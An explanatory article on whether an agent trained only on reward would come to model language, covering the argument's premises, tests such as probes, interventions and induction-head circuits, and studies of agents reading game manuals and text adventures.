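# Would an agent trained on text to achieve goals learn to model language?

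## The claim and the terms it uses

A language model is a computer system that assigns probabilities to text. Engineers usually build one by training a neural network, a large arrangement of adjustable numbers called parameters, to predict enormous amounts of writing one small piece at a time. Some AI researchers find it plausible that a system trained only to reach goals would develop similar internal machinery, even though nobody trained it to predict words. The claim assumes that text helps the system reach its goals and that the training is long and demanding.

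If the claim is right, almost any capable system in a world full of useful writing would learn to model language. Otherwise, the ability depends more on one particular training method, and a system could become very good at using text without containing anything like a language model.

### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its environment and acts on it. The environment may be a building, a video game or a set of files on a computer. The agent's policy is the mapping from what it has observed to what it does.

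Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that improve a policy using reward, a number that scores the agent's behaviour during training. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey of experiments in which agents develop their own signals, contrasts it with supervised learning, which compares each output directly with a correct answer. A reinforcement learning agent has no correct answer to copy and instead gets a score for success or failure, sometimes only after a long series of actions. The survey describes this as more flexible than supervised learning but harder to learn from.

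Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, give the standard formal version. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, and the policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in that state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, r_{k+1}$$

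where $r_{k+1}$ is the reward that arrives $k+1$ steps from now, and the discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Nothing in this sum refers to language. If the state happens to include a page of writing, the page affects training only through the actions it leads the agent to take and the rewards that follow.

A goal-trained agent is a system trained only to increase its reward or task success, not to predict text. Luketina and colleagues call a task "language-conditional" when language is part of the problem, as when the agent must carry out a written instruction. They call a task "language-assisted" when the agent could do it without the text but would do better with it, as with a game that has a manual. The claim is more surprising for language-assisted tasks, because they don't require the agent to use language.

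### Tokens, prediction and perplexity

A token is the unit of text a model handles, a word or part of a word. Next-token prediction means using the tokens so far to give a probability to each possible next token. After "the parcel is in room", a good model of English puts most of its probability on numbers and very little on "of".

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

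$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives probability 1/4 to every token that appears, its perplexity is 4, the uncertainty of a choice among 4 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token and right each time.

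### A robot, a parcel and a notice

In a hypothetical example, a robot must find a parcel that is equally likely to be in any of 12 rooms and moves after every delivery. A written notice near the entrance names the right room. The robot sees the notice through its camera as a pattern of light and dark, and begins with no knowledge of any language.

The robot earns 100 points for reaching the parcel, loses 1 point for each door it opens, and loses 1 point if it makes the detour to the notice. It gets no points for reading. A robot that ignores the notice and tries the doors in turn opens 6.5 of them on average, so it earns an average of 93.5 points. A robot that reads the notice loses 1 point for the detour and 1 for the one door it opens, so it earns 98. Reading therefore earns the robot an average of 4.5 more points per delivery.

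The case simplifies an environment from *Simple Embodied Language Learning as a Byproduct of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), in which Liu, Suri and colleagues tested whether agents learn language while solving tasks that do not strictly require it, and found that some did. Their simulated building also had 12 rooms, with a floor plan that described where the goal room was, and the agent received no reward for looking at the plan. They also explain why the text has to change from one task to the next. An agent that starts without language can learn what a sign means only by finding the thing it describes. If the sign never changes, the agent by then knows everything the sign describes and has no further reason to look at it.

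### The four premises

The case for the claim runs as follows.

1. The text carries information that would raise the agent's reward.
2. Training is strong enough to find and keep whatever raises reward.
3. Using the information requires representing the regularities of language.
4. Representing those regularities amounts to modelling language.

These premises imply that the trained agent models language. "Regularities" here means patterns such as which words can follow which and how word order changes meaning. An agent represents a regularity when it holds that regularity internally in a form the rest of its computation can use. The argument needs every premise, and small changes to the robot's situation show what happens when one fails.

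Suppose the rooms have glass doors, so the robot can see the parcel from the corridor. The notice is still true, but it no longer saves any points, and a well-trained robot will walk past it. Premise 1 therefore requires that the text be relevant and that using it let the agent score higher than it could without it.

With the solid doors back, reading is again worth 4.5 points, but the robot may never learn to read. Early in training, it can't interpret the notice. If it makes the detour and then tries the doors in turn anyway, it earns 92.5 points, one fewer than if it skips the detour, so at first the reward favours skipping the notice. Liu and colleagues describe the same circular problem in general terms: an agent has no incentive to gather information until it can use it, and it cannot learn to use information it has not yet gathered. Training may therefore settle on opening doors without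 reading. Premise 2 is about what real training reaches, so a proof that the best possible policy involves reading would not establish it. Luketina and colleagues noted in 2019 that reinforcement learning needed millions or billions of interactions and often generalised poorly to tasks only slightly different from those in training. Methods have improved since, but the premise could still fail if training does not find the best policy.

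Premise 3 depends on how varied the text is. If the notice has only 12 fixed wordings, the robot can treat each as a picture and link it to a route. It then collects the full 98 points with a table of 12 entries, without representing anything worth calling a regularity of language. But if the notice can also describe a room by its relation to another, using any of four phrases such as "the room opposite" or "the room to the left of", and can stack up to two of them, there are as many as 12 × (1 + 4 + 16) = 252 descriptions, although some will point outside the building. A table needs an entry for each. A robot that handles the phrases separately needs 12 room names, 4 relations and a rule for combining them, and it can follow a description it has never seen. The more varied the text, the more it helps the robot to learn this structure. Most of the research that Luketina and colleagues reviewed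 gave agents little reason to learn it, since the sentences came from simple templates with a small vocabulary.

Premise 4, the step from regularities to a model of language, can fail even when the robot reads successfully. If every notice has the form "the parcel is in room seven" and only the number changes, the robot can learn to find the number word and ignore everything else. It would then react in the same way to "seven room in is parcel the". It has learned that certain words name certain rooms, which is a real fact about language, but it would be very bad at predicting text. If each of the six words is a token, an ideal predictor that knows the format is certain of the first five and faces 12 equally likely possibilities for the last, which gives a perplexity of $12^{1/6}$, or about 1.5. Nearly all of the predictor's skill lies in predicting the five words that the robot ignores.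 Whether the robot nonetheless "models language" depends on how strong the conclusion is meant to be. It could mean that the agent extracts the meaning it needs, that someone could read next-token probabilities from its internal state, or that it contains a separable part that computes them.

Four premises can each look reasonable and still be unlikely to all hold. Someone who gives the first premise a probability of 80 percent, and each later one 80 percent if the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only about 41 percent. Premises 2 and 3 also conflict to some degree. Richer and more varied text makes it more likely that the agent must represent the structure of language, as premise 3 requires, but it also makes reading harder to discover by trial and error, which counts against premise 2. For example, a notice that the robot could decode by luck may be too simple to teach it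 much.

The claim could be true even if the argument fails. An agent might learn to model text for another reason, for instance because it learns to predict everything it observes, including text.

### Where the idea comes from

No single text appears to set out the whole argument. Different people have written parts of it, with somewhat different things in mind.

The early statement closest to this claim is a short proposal by Gauthier and Mordatch (2016), *A Paradigm for Situated and Goal-Driven Language Learning*. They objected to treating language as an end in itself, with systems that maximise linguistic scores on fixed collections of text. They proposed a "utilitarian" definition instead, under which an agent "understands" language only when it can use language productively to accomplish goals in its environment. In the simplest version of their scheme, a "parent" agent already speaks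 a language such as English and helps a "child" agent only when the child asks in that language. The child has goals such as reaching a place or moving an object, and it learns the parent's language because it needs the help.

Gauthier and Mordatch designed their environment to produce agents with "comprehensive predictive models of the world" that combine linguistic knowledge with other intelligent behaviour. They deliberately did not separate modelling language from predicting how objects move or what other agents believe. Their view is close to the claim but differs in important ways. They define understanding only by success, so an agent could meet the definition with any internal machinery, and the definition does not support premise 4. They also doubted that text was enough. In their example, a learner that perceives the world only through written messages is told that there is a table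 to its left, puts a box of eggs on it and loses the eggs, because nobody mentioned that the table was missing a leg. They proposed a research programme and reported no experimental results.

*Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2017) adopted Mordatch's definition of understanding for experiments with groups of simulated agents that shared a reward and could send each other symbols. The agents typically learned to send the symbol for "go" first, so that the listener could start moving before it received the destination. This is good evidence that pursuing goals can produce something language-like. But the agents invented their own code and had no existing text to model. Gauthier and Mordatch had already set aside such invented languages as a separate problem from acquiring a language that others speak.

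A bolder version of the claim appears in a comment on the discussion site LessWrong, under Jacob Cannell's post *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, which proposed raising artificial agents inside simulated societies. The comment describes systems like GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, as artificial "linguistic cortices", after the areas of the brain that handle language, and as tools that a brain could use. According to the comment, a more brain-like general intelligence would grow its own linguistic cortex purely by learning actively in a social environment, and that cortex would be only one module among many. Treating language as a separate module goes further than Gauthier and Mordatch, who declined to separate language from the rest of the agent's predictions. The comment also concerns an agent immersed in conversation, which offers more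 to learn from than notices on a wall.

Another participant objected that nobody yet knows how to make simulated agents learn a language from scratch. The answer was that the obvious method is to copy a human child's surroundings and train a sufficiently powerful general model there, perhaps on ten years of data from a thousand volunteers who each give a couple of weeks. On this view, nobody had done it partly because nobody had bothered, and perhaps also because current systems learn too slowly. A participant writing as "beren" thought the expense was a much more serious obstacle. Because Cannell's plan keeps most information about the modern world out of the simulation, the agents could not just learn from the internet, and beren argued that someone would have to recreate the whole process by which a civilisation produces its data. Cannell replied that an agent might need the equivalent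 of 20 years of experience, which parallel running could compress about a hundredfold.

The claim allows a goal-trained agent to read any amount of human writing, provided that its designers never train it to predict that writing. Part of beren's point still holds. Text already exists in vast quantities, whereas reward exists only after an agent has acted, so training on reward also requires the resources to carry out those actions.

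### Why the claim is easy to believe without a test

Today's leading agents use language very well in pursuit of goals, but they do not show whether training on goals alone would teach an agent to model language. Their developers first put them through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in a large body of text, and only then train them on goals. These agents contain the machinery of a language model because pretraining built it. Their fluency shows that later training on goals can preserve and redirect that machinery. They also do not show that training on goals alone would fail, since nobody has observed the same systems trying to learn without pretraining.

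Research that sounds like a direct test often includes a text predictor. In *Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch*, Donati, Quispe and colleagues (2021) set out to train a system to produce language by reinforcement learning alone. Such methods work poorly when the agent has very many actions to choose from, and an agent choosing its next word has the entire vocabulary. They therefore gave the untrained learner a generic language model, which could already predict plausible words, to shorten the list of candidate words at each step.

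*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) rewarded models for communicating successfully, much as in Gauthier and Mordatch's example of a parent and child. It fine-tuned existing language models, which could already predict text. Limits on the communication channel changed the speaking model's behavior in interpretable ways, but its scores on linguistic tests did not yet improve. That result is weak evidence about a learner that starts with no language, because these models had already learned much of theirs through prediction before they received any reward.

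## What would count as a language model inside an agent

Before researchers can test the claim on a learner that starts with no language, they have to decide what would count as a language model inside it. The weak, middle and strong versions of the conclusion set different standards, and an agent can meet a weaker one without meeting a stronger one.

### The three versions

In the weak sense, an agent models language if it extracts the meaning it needs from a text. Its behaviour should change to match when someone changes the text in a way that matters to the reward, but stay the same when someone rewords the text and keeps its meaning. This has to hold for texts the agent didn't see in training, since otherwise a table of memorised notices would qualify.

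The middle version is that someone could read next-token probabilities from the agent's internal state. Write $h_i$ for the activity inside the agent after it has read the first $i$ tokens. The middle version requires a simple function $g$ for which

$$g(h_i) \approx p(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

on new text, where $p$ is the true probability of each possible next token. The match is a matter of degree, and perplexity measures it.

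In the strong version, the agent contains a separable part that computes next-token probabilities. Researchers could remove this part from the network, give it only text, and get those probabilities without further training.

The robot that looks only for the number word in "the parcel is in room seven" meets the weak version but fails the middle one. Its internal state stays the same until it reads the number, so any forecast computed from that state is the same for all six tokens. The best such forecast gives a probability of 1/6 to each of the five fixed words and splits the remaining 1/6 among the 12 possible numbers. Its perplexity is about 9.1, compared with about 1.5 for an ideal predictor.

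An agent can also meet the middle version and fail the strong one. Suppose half the notices continue after "the parcel is in" with a room number and half with a relation such as "the room opposite room seven". The robot's state records its place in the sentence, because the robot has to know when a description begins. The robot doesn't need to know that the two continuations are equally common, since it will act correctly on whichever one comes. A probe trained on the robot's state can learn the even split from its own training examples and then give excellent next-token probabilities, even though no part of the robot computes them. Changing the split to 90 and 10 percent would change the best predictor without changing the best robot.

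The strong version implies the middle one, because if part of the agent computes the probabilities, anyone can read them from its output. Neither implies the weak version, because an agent could predict text well without using what the text means.

### Induction heads

The strong version requires a circuit, a part of a trained network that carries out an identifiable computation. The induction head is a well-documented example from language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies it across 34 transformers. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which pick out earlier positions in the text and bring information from them to the current position.

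Suppose token B came straight after token A earlier in a text, and A has just appeared again. Two heads in different layers then work together.

1. The head in the earlier layer gives every position a record of the token just before it, so B's position now carries a record of A.
2. The induction head searches for a position whose record matches the current token, A, and finds B's position.
3. It copies B from there, which raises the probability that the model gives to B as the next token.

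Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by how they behave on repeated sequences of random tokens. The heads attend to the token that followed the current one last time, and they raise its probability. This works for any pair of tokens, so it isn't a stored table of common phrases. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model with working induction heads is better than one without them at completing "Durs" with "leys", because the name has appeared before. It is worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" came after both earlier uses of "Mrs".

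These heads appear abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Before this window, perplexity at the 500th token of a passage is at most about 14 percent lower than at the 50th, and afterwards it is about a third lower. Models with only one layer never improve in this way, unless researchers alter the design so that a single layer can do the matching. In small models built only from attention heads, removing the induction heads removes almost all of the improvement. This is strong evidence that the heads cause the improvement in those small models, but for large models Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlations.

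An induction head alone is close to being a very small language model. N-gram models, an older type of language model, predict each token from counts of what followed the last few tokens. To cope with rare phrases, they can blend counts for longer and shorter stretches of context. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can do much the same. Such a circuit would meet the strong version at low quality, since it predicts only from patterns in the text it is given.

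An agent trained to achieve goals would often benefit from searching its memory for a match to its current input and retrieving what came next. For example, if a notice names "the green room" and a robot has passed a green door, it helps the robot to find that memory and retrieve what came after it. Raising the probability of the next word doesn't help a robot whose only outputs are movements, but it would help an agent that has to type a long file name exactly as it appeared before. That agent could learn from reward alone to copy the name.

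The little evidence available suggests that agents learn to search their memories without copying the next token. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a transformer that gets reward only at the end of each attempt to find a goal in a branching tree. Training produces one attention head that looks up actions the agent has already tried and suppresses them, and another that detects failure and makes the agent back up. The first head does nearly the opposite of an induction head, because it uses the past to avoid repetition. In *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) built the matching step into a transformer by hand. On a task of finding a hidden key and then a door, their network needed 27 times less data than the original method. This is good evidence that the matching step is useful to agents,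 but no evidence that reward would produce it, because the network had the heads from the start and learned from records of other agents learning.

Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, found that induction heads closely resemble an established model of how people recall events. The search these heads perform may therefore be a general way to use memory. Finding it in an agent would be little evidence that the agent contains a language model, unless the circuit also produced probabilities for tokens.

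### Reading the information out

The cheapest test is a probe, a small model trained to read a given piece of information out of a network's internal activity. Liu and colleagues used one on their agents that read floor plans. A linear probe has the form

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b)$$

where $h$ is the activity, $W$ and $b$ are numbers that the researchers fit to examples with known answers, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The network itself doesn't change. To test the middle version, researchers would fit the probe to predict the next token.

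A probe can succeed because of what it learned in its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed how large this effect can be in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to name each word's part of speech from the activity of ELMo, a language model. Then they made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which tag goes with which word. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

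A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, where the tags meant nothing. A slightly larger probe, with one hidden layer, scored about the same on the real task (97.3 percent) but much higher on the control (92.8 percent). When the task was to find which other word in the sentence each word depends on, the larger probe did better on the control (93.0 percent) than on the real task (92.3 percent).

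Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that they don't resemble language closely. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is just to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new type of probe that scored about 74 percent on a control task. That score made it seem the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper attributed the conflict to the assumption that a high control score can come only from the probe.

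Researchers still disagree about how powerful a probe should be. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), some want the simplest probe, so that its success can be attributed to the network, while others want the most powerful one, because a weak probe underestimates what information the network contains. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates three questions: whether the information is present, whether a linear probe can extract it, and how complex a decoder must be to do so.

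For the middle version, it isn't enough that the information is present, because an agent that remembers every word it has read already holds everything needed to work out an ideal predictor's forecast. *Excess Separability* (2026) reviews the result that a powerful enough probe can recover anything computable from the network's input. A large probe on such an agent would itself be a language model, trained by the researchers. The definition therefore requires a simple function $g$. A fair test would also fit the same probe to the raw words and to an untrained network of the same design, and would count only the agent's advantage over both. A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the agent lacks a language model, since the information may be in a form that the probe can't use.

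Even a simple probe can detect a quantity that is only a by-product of what a network encodes. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a transformer to navigate new grids and mazes. In the grids, a linear probe could accurately read the expected future reward at each location, but it did better when the researchers replaced the true walking distance to the goal with straight-line distance. They concluded that the network encoded the layout of the grid and that the apparent estimate of reward was a by-product. A next-token probe could mislead in the same way, for instance if an agent tracked its place in a sentence for some other purpose.

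### Changing the state

A network can also hold information that it never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing. To find out whether the agent uses a piece of information, researchers have to alter it and check whether the behaviour changes as they predicted. If the robot uses its internal record of "seven", it should go to room nine when they replace that record with its record of "nine", and this result would support the weak version.

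Researchers need a different intervention to test whether the robot uses expectations about words. Suppose a smudge covers one word of the notice. If the robot uses the rest of the sentence to guess the word, it should read the smudged word differently when researchers alter its expectation. If its reading doesn't change, the probabilities that researchers read from its state with a probe may not affect what it does.

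Fang and Rajan ran interventions of this kind in their mazes. When they let the network use only its memories of the current location at the last layer, its decisions were as good as before. When they excluded its memories of the path between the start of the maze and the reward, its decisions got worse. This fits their account, in which the network marks memories along the path in advance and later looks up the right action. They trained the network on correct actions, not reward, so it isn't a goal-trained agent in the strict sense, but the same method would work on one.

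Researchers also use interventions to search for whole circuits, but recent work has made it harder to trust any single result. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined a tiny network that computes whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Of 56 candidate logical formulas for the task, four were equally valid matches for the network's internal activity. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that in language models, replacing the examples used to find a circuit with others of the same meaning can produce a substantially different circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a model may use different mechanisms for different examples of one task, and that standard methods can merge these into one circuit.

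*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that circuit evidence changes with reasonable choices of analysis. It also tested whether its circuits could replace one another and found that they could not. This counts against what it considers the strongest objection to its finding, that the different circuits are equivalent descriptions of one mechanism. The strong version therefore needs more than a diagram of a circuit, and whoever claims to have found the part should be able to run it.

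### Running the part alone

Speech recognition offers the clearest examples of this test. In *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020) worked with systems that learn only from recordings paired with transcripts. Such a system can predict the next token of a transcript from both the sound and the tokens it has already written. When Meng and colleagues removed the contribution of the sound, the rest of the system still gave probabilities for the next token from the previous tokens alone, so the recogniser had learned an internal language model.

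Zeyer, Merboldt and colleagues (2021), in *Librispeech Transducer Model with Internal Language Model Prior Correction*, measured how good one of these models was. The internal model had a perplexity of 31.4 when they replaced the sound signal with its average over the recording, and 47.1 when they replaced it with zeros. Two ordinary language models trained on separate text scored 15.4 and 14.4. The recogniser had learned to model text, but much less well than they had. Late in training, the internal model's perplexity kept falling with the averaged signal but rose slightly with zeros. A part cut off from its usual inputs may behave oddly, so one bad score wouldn't prove that it models text poorly.

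The engineers had given this recogniser a component that sees only the previous text, which made separation easy. In *Label-Context-Dependent Internal Language Model Estimation for CTC*, Yang, Phan and colleagues (2025) studied a harder case, a recogniser that has no such component and whose formula treats each output as independent of the others once the sound has been processed. They trained a small language model to imitate the recogniser's probabilities for text, then used it to correct for those probabilities when they added an outside language model. On recordings of TED talks, the error rate was 15.9 percent without a correction. The best correction that ignored context lowered it to 14.7 percent, and the best one that used context lowered it to 13.8 percent. The improvement from using context is good indirect evidence that the recogniser had learned how words depend on earlier words.

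But nobody cut out a part and ran it, so the result supports the middle version more than the strong one. The imitator also had the same weakness as a probe. Without special precautions, it performed much like a language model trained directly on the transcripts, so it could have learned most of its skill from them.

### Hard cases

An agent that memorises each notice as an arbitrary symbol fails all three versions, however much reward it earns, because it can't handle a new notice. High scores on text-based tasks don't rule out this kind of memorisation. In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) removed the meaning from the text given to game-playing agents and found that an agent could still score highly.

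Whether a classifier that spots one keyword meets the weak version depends on the environment. If the word "seven" always means that the parcel is in room seven, the classifier extracts everything it needs and meets the weak version. If some notices read "the parcel is not in room seven", it fails. Anyone who claims that an agent meets the weak version should therefore say which texts the claim covers. The classifier fails the middle version in both environments, for the same reason as the robot that looks only for the number word.

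A transcriber that copies text perfectly but can't continue it has no language model. This can happen with clear print, because each letter is legible on its own and predicting the next one doesn't help. The transcriber's memory may still contain every word on the page, so a powerful probe could use those words to make good predictions, and we would wrongly conclude that the transcriber has a language model. Speech recognisers do learn to model text, because predicting words helps them choose between ones that sound alike. They can meet the strong version without the weak one, since they can predict words and write them down without using what they mean.

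Suppose instead that a network gives every complete sentence $x$ a score $s(x)$ and never gives a probability for a token. Its scores define a language model indirectly. The probability of a next token would be

$$p(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i) = \frac{\sum_{x \text{ beginning } x_1 \dots x_{i+1}} e^{s(x)}}{\sum_{x \text{ beginning } x_1 \dots x_i} e^{s(x)}}$$

if $e^{s(x)}$ is proportional to the probability of the sentence. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and five still to come, the lower sum has $10^{20}$ terms. A function that had to add them up wouldn't be simple, so the network fails the middle version unless its state part-way through a sentence already summarises the possible endings. If it only puts sentences in order, it doesn't define probabilities at all: "A is more likely than B" is equally true at 51 to 49 and at 99 to 1.

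Diffusion language models show that a system can model language without being trained to predict the next token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares the common "masked" type with ordinary language models. An ordinary model learns $p(x^i \mid x^1, \dots, x^{i-1})$. A masked diffusion model learns to restore hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides, which means learning $p(x^i \mid \mathbf{x}_t)$, where $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the text with a random share $t$ of its tokens hidden.

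Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained a diffusion language model from scratch with 8 billion parameters. It was competitive with LLaMA3 8B, an ordinary language model of the same size, at learning from examples in its input, and it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o at completing poems in reverse. *LLaDA2.0* (2025), which scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters, noted that diffusion models trained from scratch still lagged behind the best ordinary models overall. Diffusion models are still language models, and you can get next-token probabilities from one by hiding all the text after a given point and reading the model's prediction for the first hidden position.

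An agent's internal model might likewise have no preferred direction. The robot's camera takes in the whole notice at once, so the robot never has to wait for the next word. Researchers could miss what the robot had learned if they tested it only on the next word. They should also cover a word in the middle of the notice and try to read the missing word from the robot's internal state.

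## When agents learn to read from reward

The first premise, that the text carries information that would raise the agent's reward, fails if the agent can get the same information more easily another way.

### What reading is worth

Suppose the parcel is equally likely to be in any of $n$ rooms, and count every cost in room visits. A robot that tries the rooms in turn makes

$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + n}{n} = \frac{n+1}{2}$$

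visits on average, while one that already knows the right room makes 1. Knowing the room therefore saves $(n-1)/2$ visits. If reading the notice costs as much as $c$ visits, it pays only when

$$\frac{n-1}{2} > c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad n > 2c + 1.$$

If reading the notice takes as long as visiting one room, it helps only when there are more than 3 rooms. With exactly 3, reading makes no difference on average. With 4 it saves an average of half a visit, and with 12 it saves 4.5. If the notice hangs in a far corner and reading it takes as long as 6 visits, even a robot with 12 rooms to search should ignore it.

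The robot may also have a better option than blind search. Suppose a coloured lamp narrows the parcel's location to 3 of the 12 rooms. A robot that relies on the lamp makes 2 visits on average. Reading the notice counts as one visit, so a robot that reads it and then goes to the right room also makes 2. The robot therefore gains nothing by reading, even though the notice gives more information than the lamp.

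A habit can have the same effect. If the parcel is in room one with probability $p$, and otherwise equally likely to be in any of the other 11 rooms, a robot that always starts with room one makes $p + 7(1-p)$ visits on average. When $p$ is above 5/6, this average is below 2, and the robot should stop reading.

Text therefore satisfies the first premise only if it works better than the easiest substitute. Researchers can't work this out on paper for a real task, so they usually train one agent with the text and another without it. The comparison can mislead if the agent without the text is weak, or if the two agents differ in some other way.

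### Learning from a game manual

In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2014) ran this comparison on Civilization II, a strategy game in which players build cities and armies. Their program had the official manual, 2,083 sentences written for people. The program played against the computer opponent in Freeciv, an open-source version of the game.

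At each step, the program simulated 500 short continuations of the game and used the scores to adjust a neural network. For each action the program considered, the network did three things.

1. It chose the one sentence of the manual that it rated most relevant.
2. It labelled each word of that sentence as describing an action, a situation or neither.
3. It combined the labelled words with facts about the game to estimate how good the action was.

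Nobody marked the right sentences or the right labels for it. The only feedback was the program's score relative to its opponent's.

The program won 53.7 percent of its games within 100 steps, while the best version without text won 26.1 percent. In full-length games the figures were 65.4 and 31.5 percent. (Earlier publications of the same work gave higher win rates for full games, because the game software crashed more often when the program was losing.)

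Branavan and colleagues also tested the program with the manual's words in random order, which kept the vocabulary but destroyed the advice. The program still won 40.3 percent of its games. About half of the apparent benefit of the text therefore didn't come from the manual's advice. It probably came from the larger network used in the version with text.

The other half does come from reading, but the program didn't learn to read entirely from the game. A separate parser had already worked out the grammar of every sentence, including each word's part of speech and which other word it depends on. When Branavan and colleagues removed the labelling step, which used this information, the program won 46.7 percent of its games. With 200 games per version, the gap between that and the 40.3 percent for the shuffled manual could be chance. The full program's lead over the shuffled manual, 53.7 percent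 to 40.3, is harder to explain by chance, but the full program depended on the parser. From the score, it learned mostly which words go with which parts of the game, such as linking grassland on the map to the words "city" and "build".

The manual never changed, so a program that kept learning across games would eventually have stopped needing it. This one started every game with all its parameters at zero, so it had to learn the game and the manual together each time. The manual still lost its value during a single game, because it mainly advises beginners on how to open. After about 25 steps, the network relied increasingly on the state of the game. A version that lost access to the manual after 50 steps won 53.3 percent of its games, about the same as the version that kept it.

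### Word order in text games

An agent playing a text game has to read descriptions of a place and type commands, but it may be able to ignore most of the structure of language. Narasimhan, Kulkarni and Barzilay (2015), in *Language Understanding for Text-based Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much of that structure an agent needed. Their agent used a network that processes words in order, and it learned everything, including the meaning of each word, from the game's rewards. They compared it with two simpler agents. One received only how often each word appeared in the text, and the other only how often each pair of neighbouring words appeared.

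They designed their first game, Home World, to defeat the simpler agents. It has four rooms and a vocabulary of 84 words, and the player gets tasks such as "Not you are sleepy now but you are hungry now". The right response is to go to the kitchen and eat the apple. If "sleepy" and "hungry" trade places, the player should go to bed instead, but the sentence still contains the same words and the same neighbouring pairs. The agent that counted words completed 46 percent of its tasks, the agent that counted pairs completed 48 percent, and the agent that read the words in order completed 100 percent.

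Other developers wrote the second game, Fantasy World, to entertain people. It has a vocabulary of 1,340 words and up to 100 descriptions of a single room. The task was to cross a broken bridge without falling off. An agent that counted words succeeded in 82 percent of attempts, one that counted pairs of words in 97 percent, and one that read the words in order in 96 percent. The agent that counted pairs found worse routes than the one that read in order, so it earned less reward overall. But for finishing the task, its crude substitute for grammar worked as well as reading in order. Sentence structure mattered a great deal only in the first game, which was designed to make it matter.

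The agent could reuse some of what it learned. When Narasimhan and colleagues rearranged the map of Home World, an agent that kept the part of the network that had learned to process text reached the best policy almost 20 rounds of training sooner than one that started from scratch. Words such as "pizza" and "kitchen" started at random positions in the network's internal representation and ended up close to "hungry".

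However, the perfect score in Home World doesn't show that the agent learned a general rule for "not". The game has 12 task descriptions and at most 3 descriptions of each room, which makes at most 144 combinations. The agent saw the same combinations in training and testing, so it could have learned the right response to each one separately.

### Playing without the meaning

Yao and colleagues found that this kind of memorisation is enough in much harder games. They used 12 text adventures written by and for people, including Zork I. Their basic agent estimated the long-run reward of each possible command from the current description and the command's wording. They trained it for 100,000 steps on each game, using eight copies at once, and averaged three runs.

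Yao and colleagues then removed the meaning from the game's text by replacing every description and command with a random code derived from its hash, which made the game unplayable for a person. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random. The same text always produces the same number, but two texts that differ by one word produce unrelated numbers.

The table gives scores as a fraction of the points available in each game, averaged over the 12 games. The final score is the average over the last 100 attempts of training, and the best score is the highest the agent reached at any time.

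| What the agent received | Final score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Meaningless codes | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Name of the location in place of the description | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Full text, plus extra training to recover commands | 0.23 | 0.40 |

The meaning of the words made no clear difference. The agent with meaningless codes did at least as well as the agent with real text on every game except Zork I, but almost all of the difference between them comes from one game, Pentari, where the final score was 51.9 out of 70 with codes and 26.5 with text. Without Pentari, both versions average 0.20.

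The version that received only the location's name helps to explain why. In Zork I, the player can move a rug in the living room and reveal a trap door. The full descriptions before and after this move differ, so they have different codes, and the agent can learn a separate response to each. But the location's name is "Living Room" both times. An agent that has only the name often can't tell where it is in the story, and it fails to repeat its successes. In Detective, it once reached 350 points but averaged only 86.3 at the end of training, compared with 290 for the agents with full text or codes. The agents needed the text to tell situations apart, and they can do that with meaningless codes too.

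Labels were enough because of how researchers usually set up these games. The agent plays the same game again and again and takes its test in that game too. Events are mostly predictable. At each point the agent also receives a list of the commands that will work, so it never has to compose one, and the list is short enough to memorise. Under these conditions the cheapest substitute for reading is a table of which command worked in which situation. (Networks trained on labelled examples also take shortcuts like this.)

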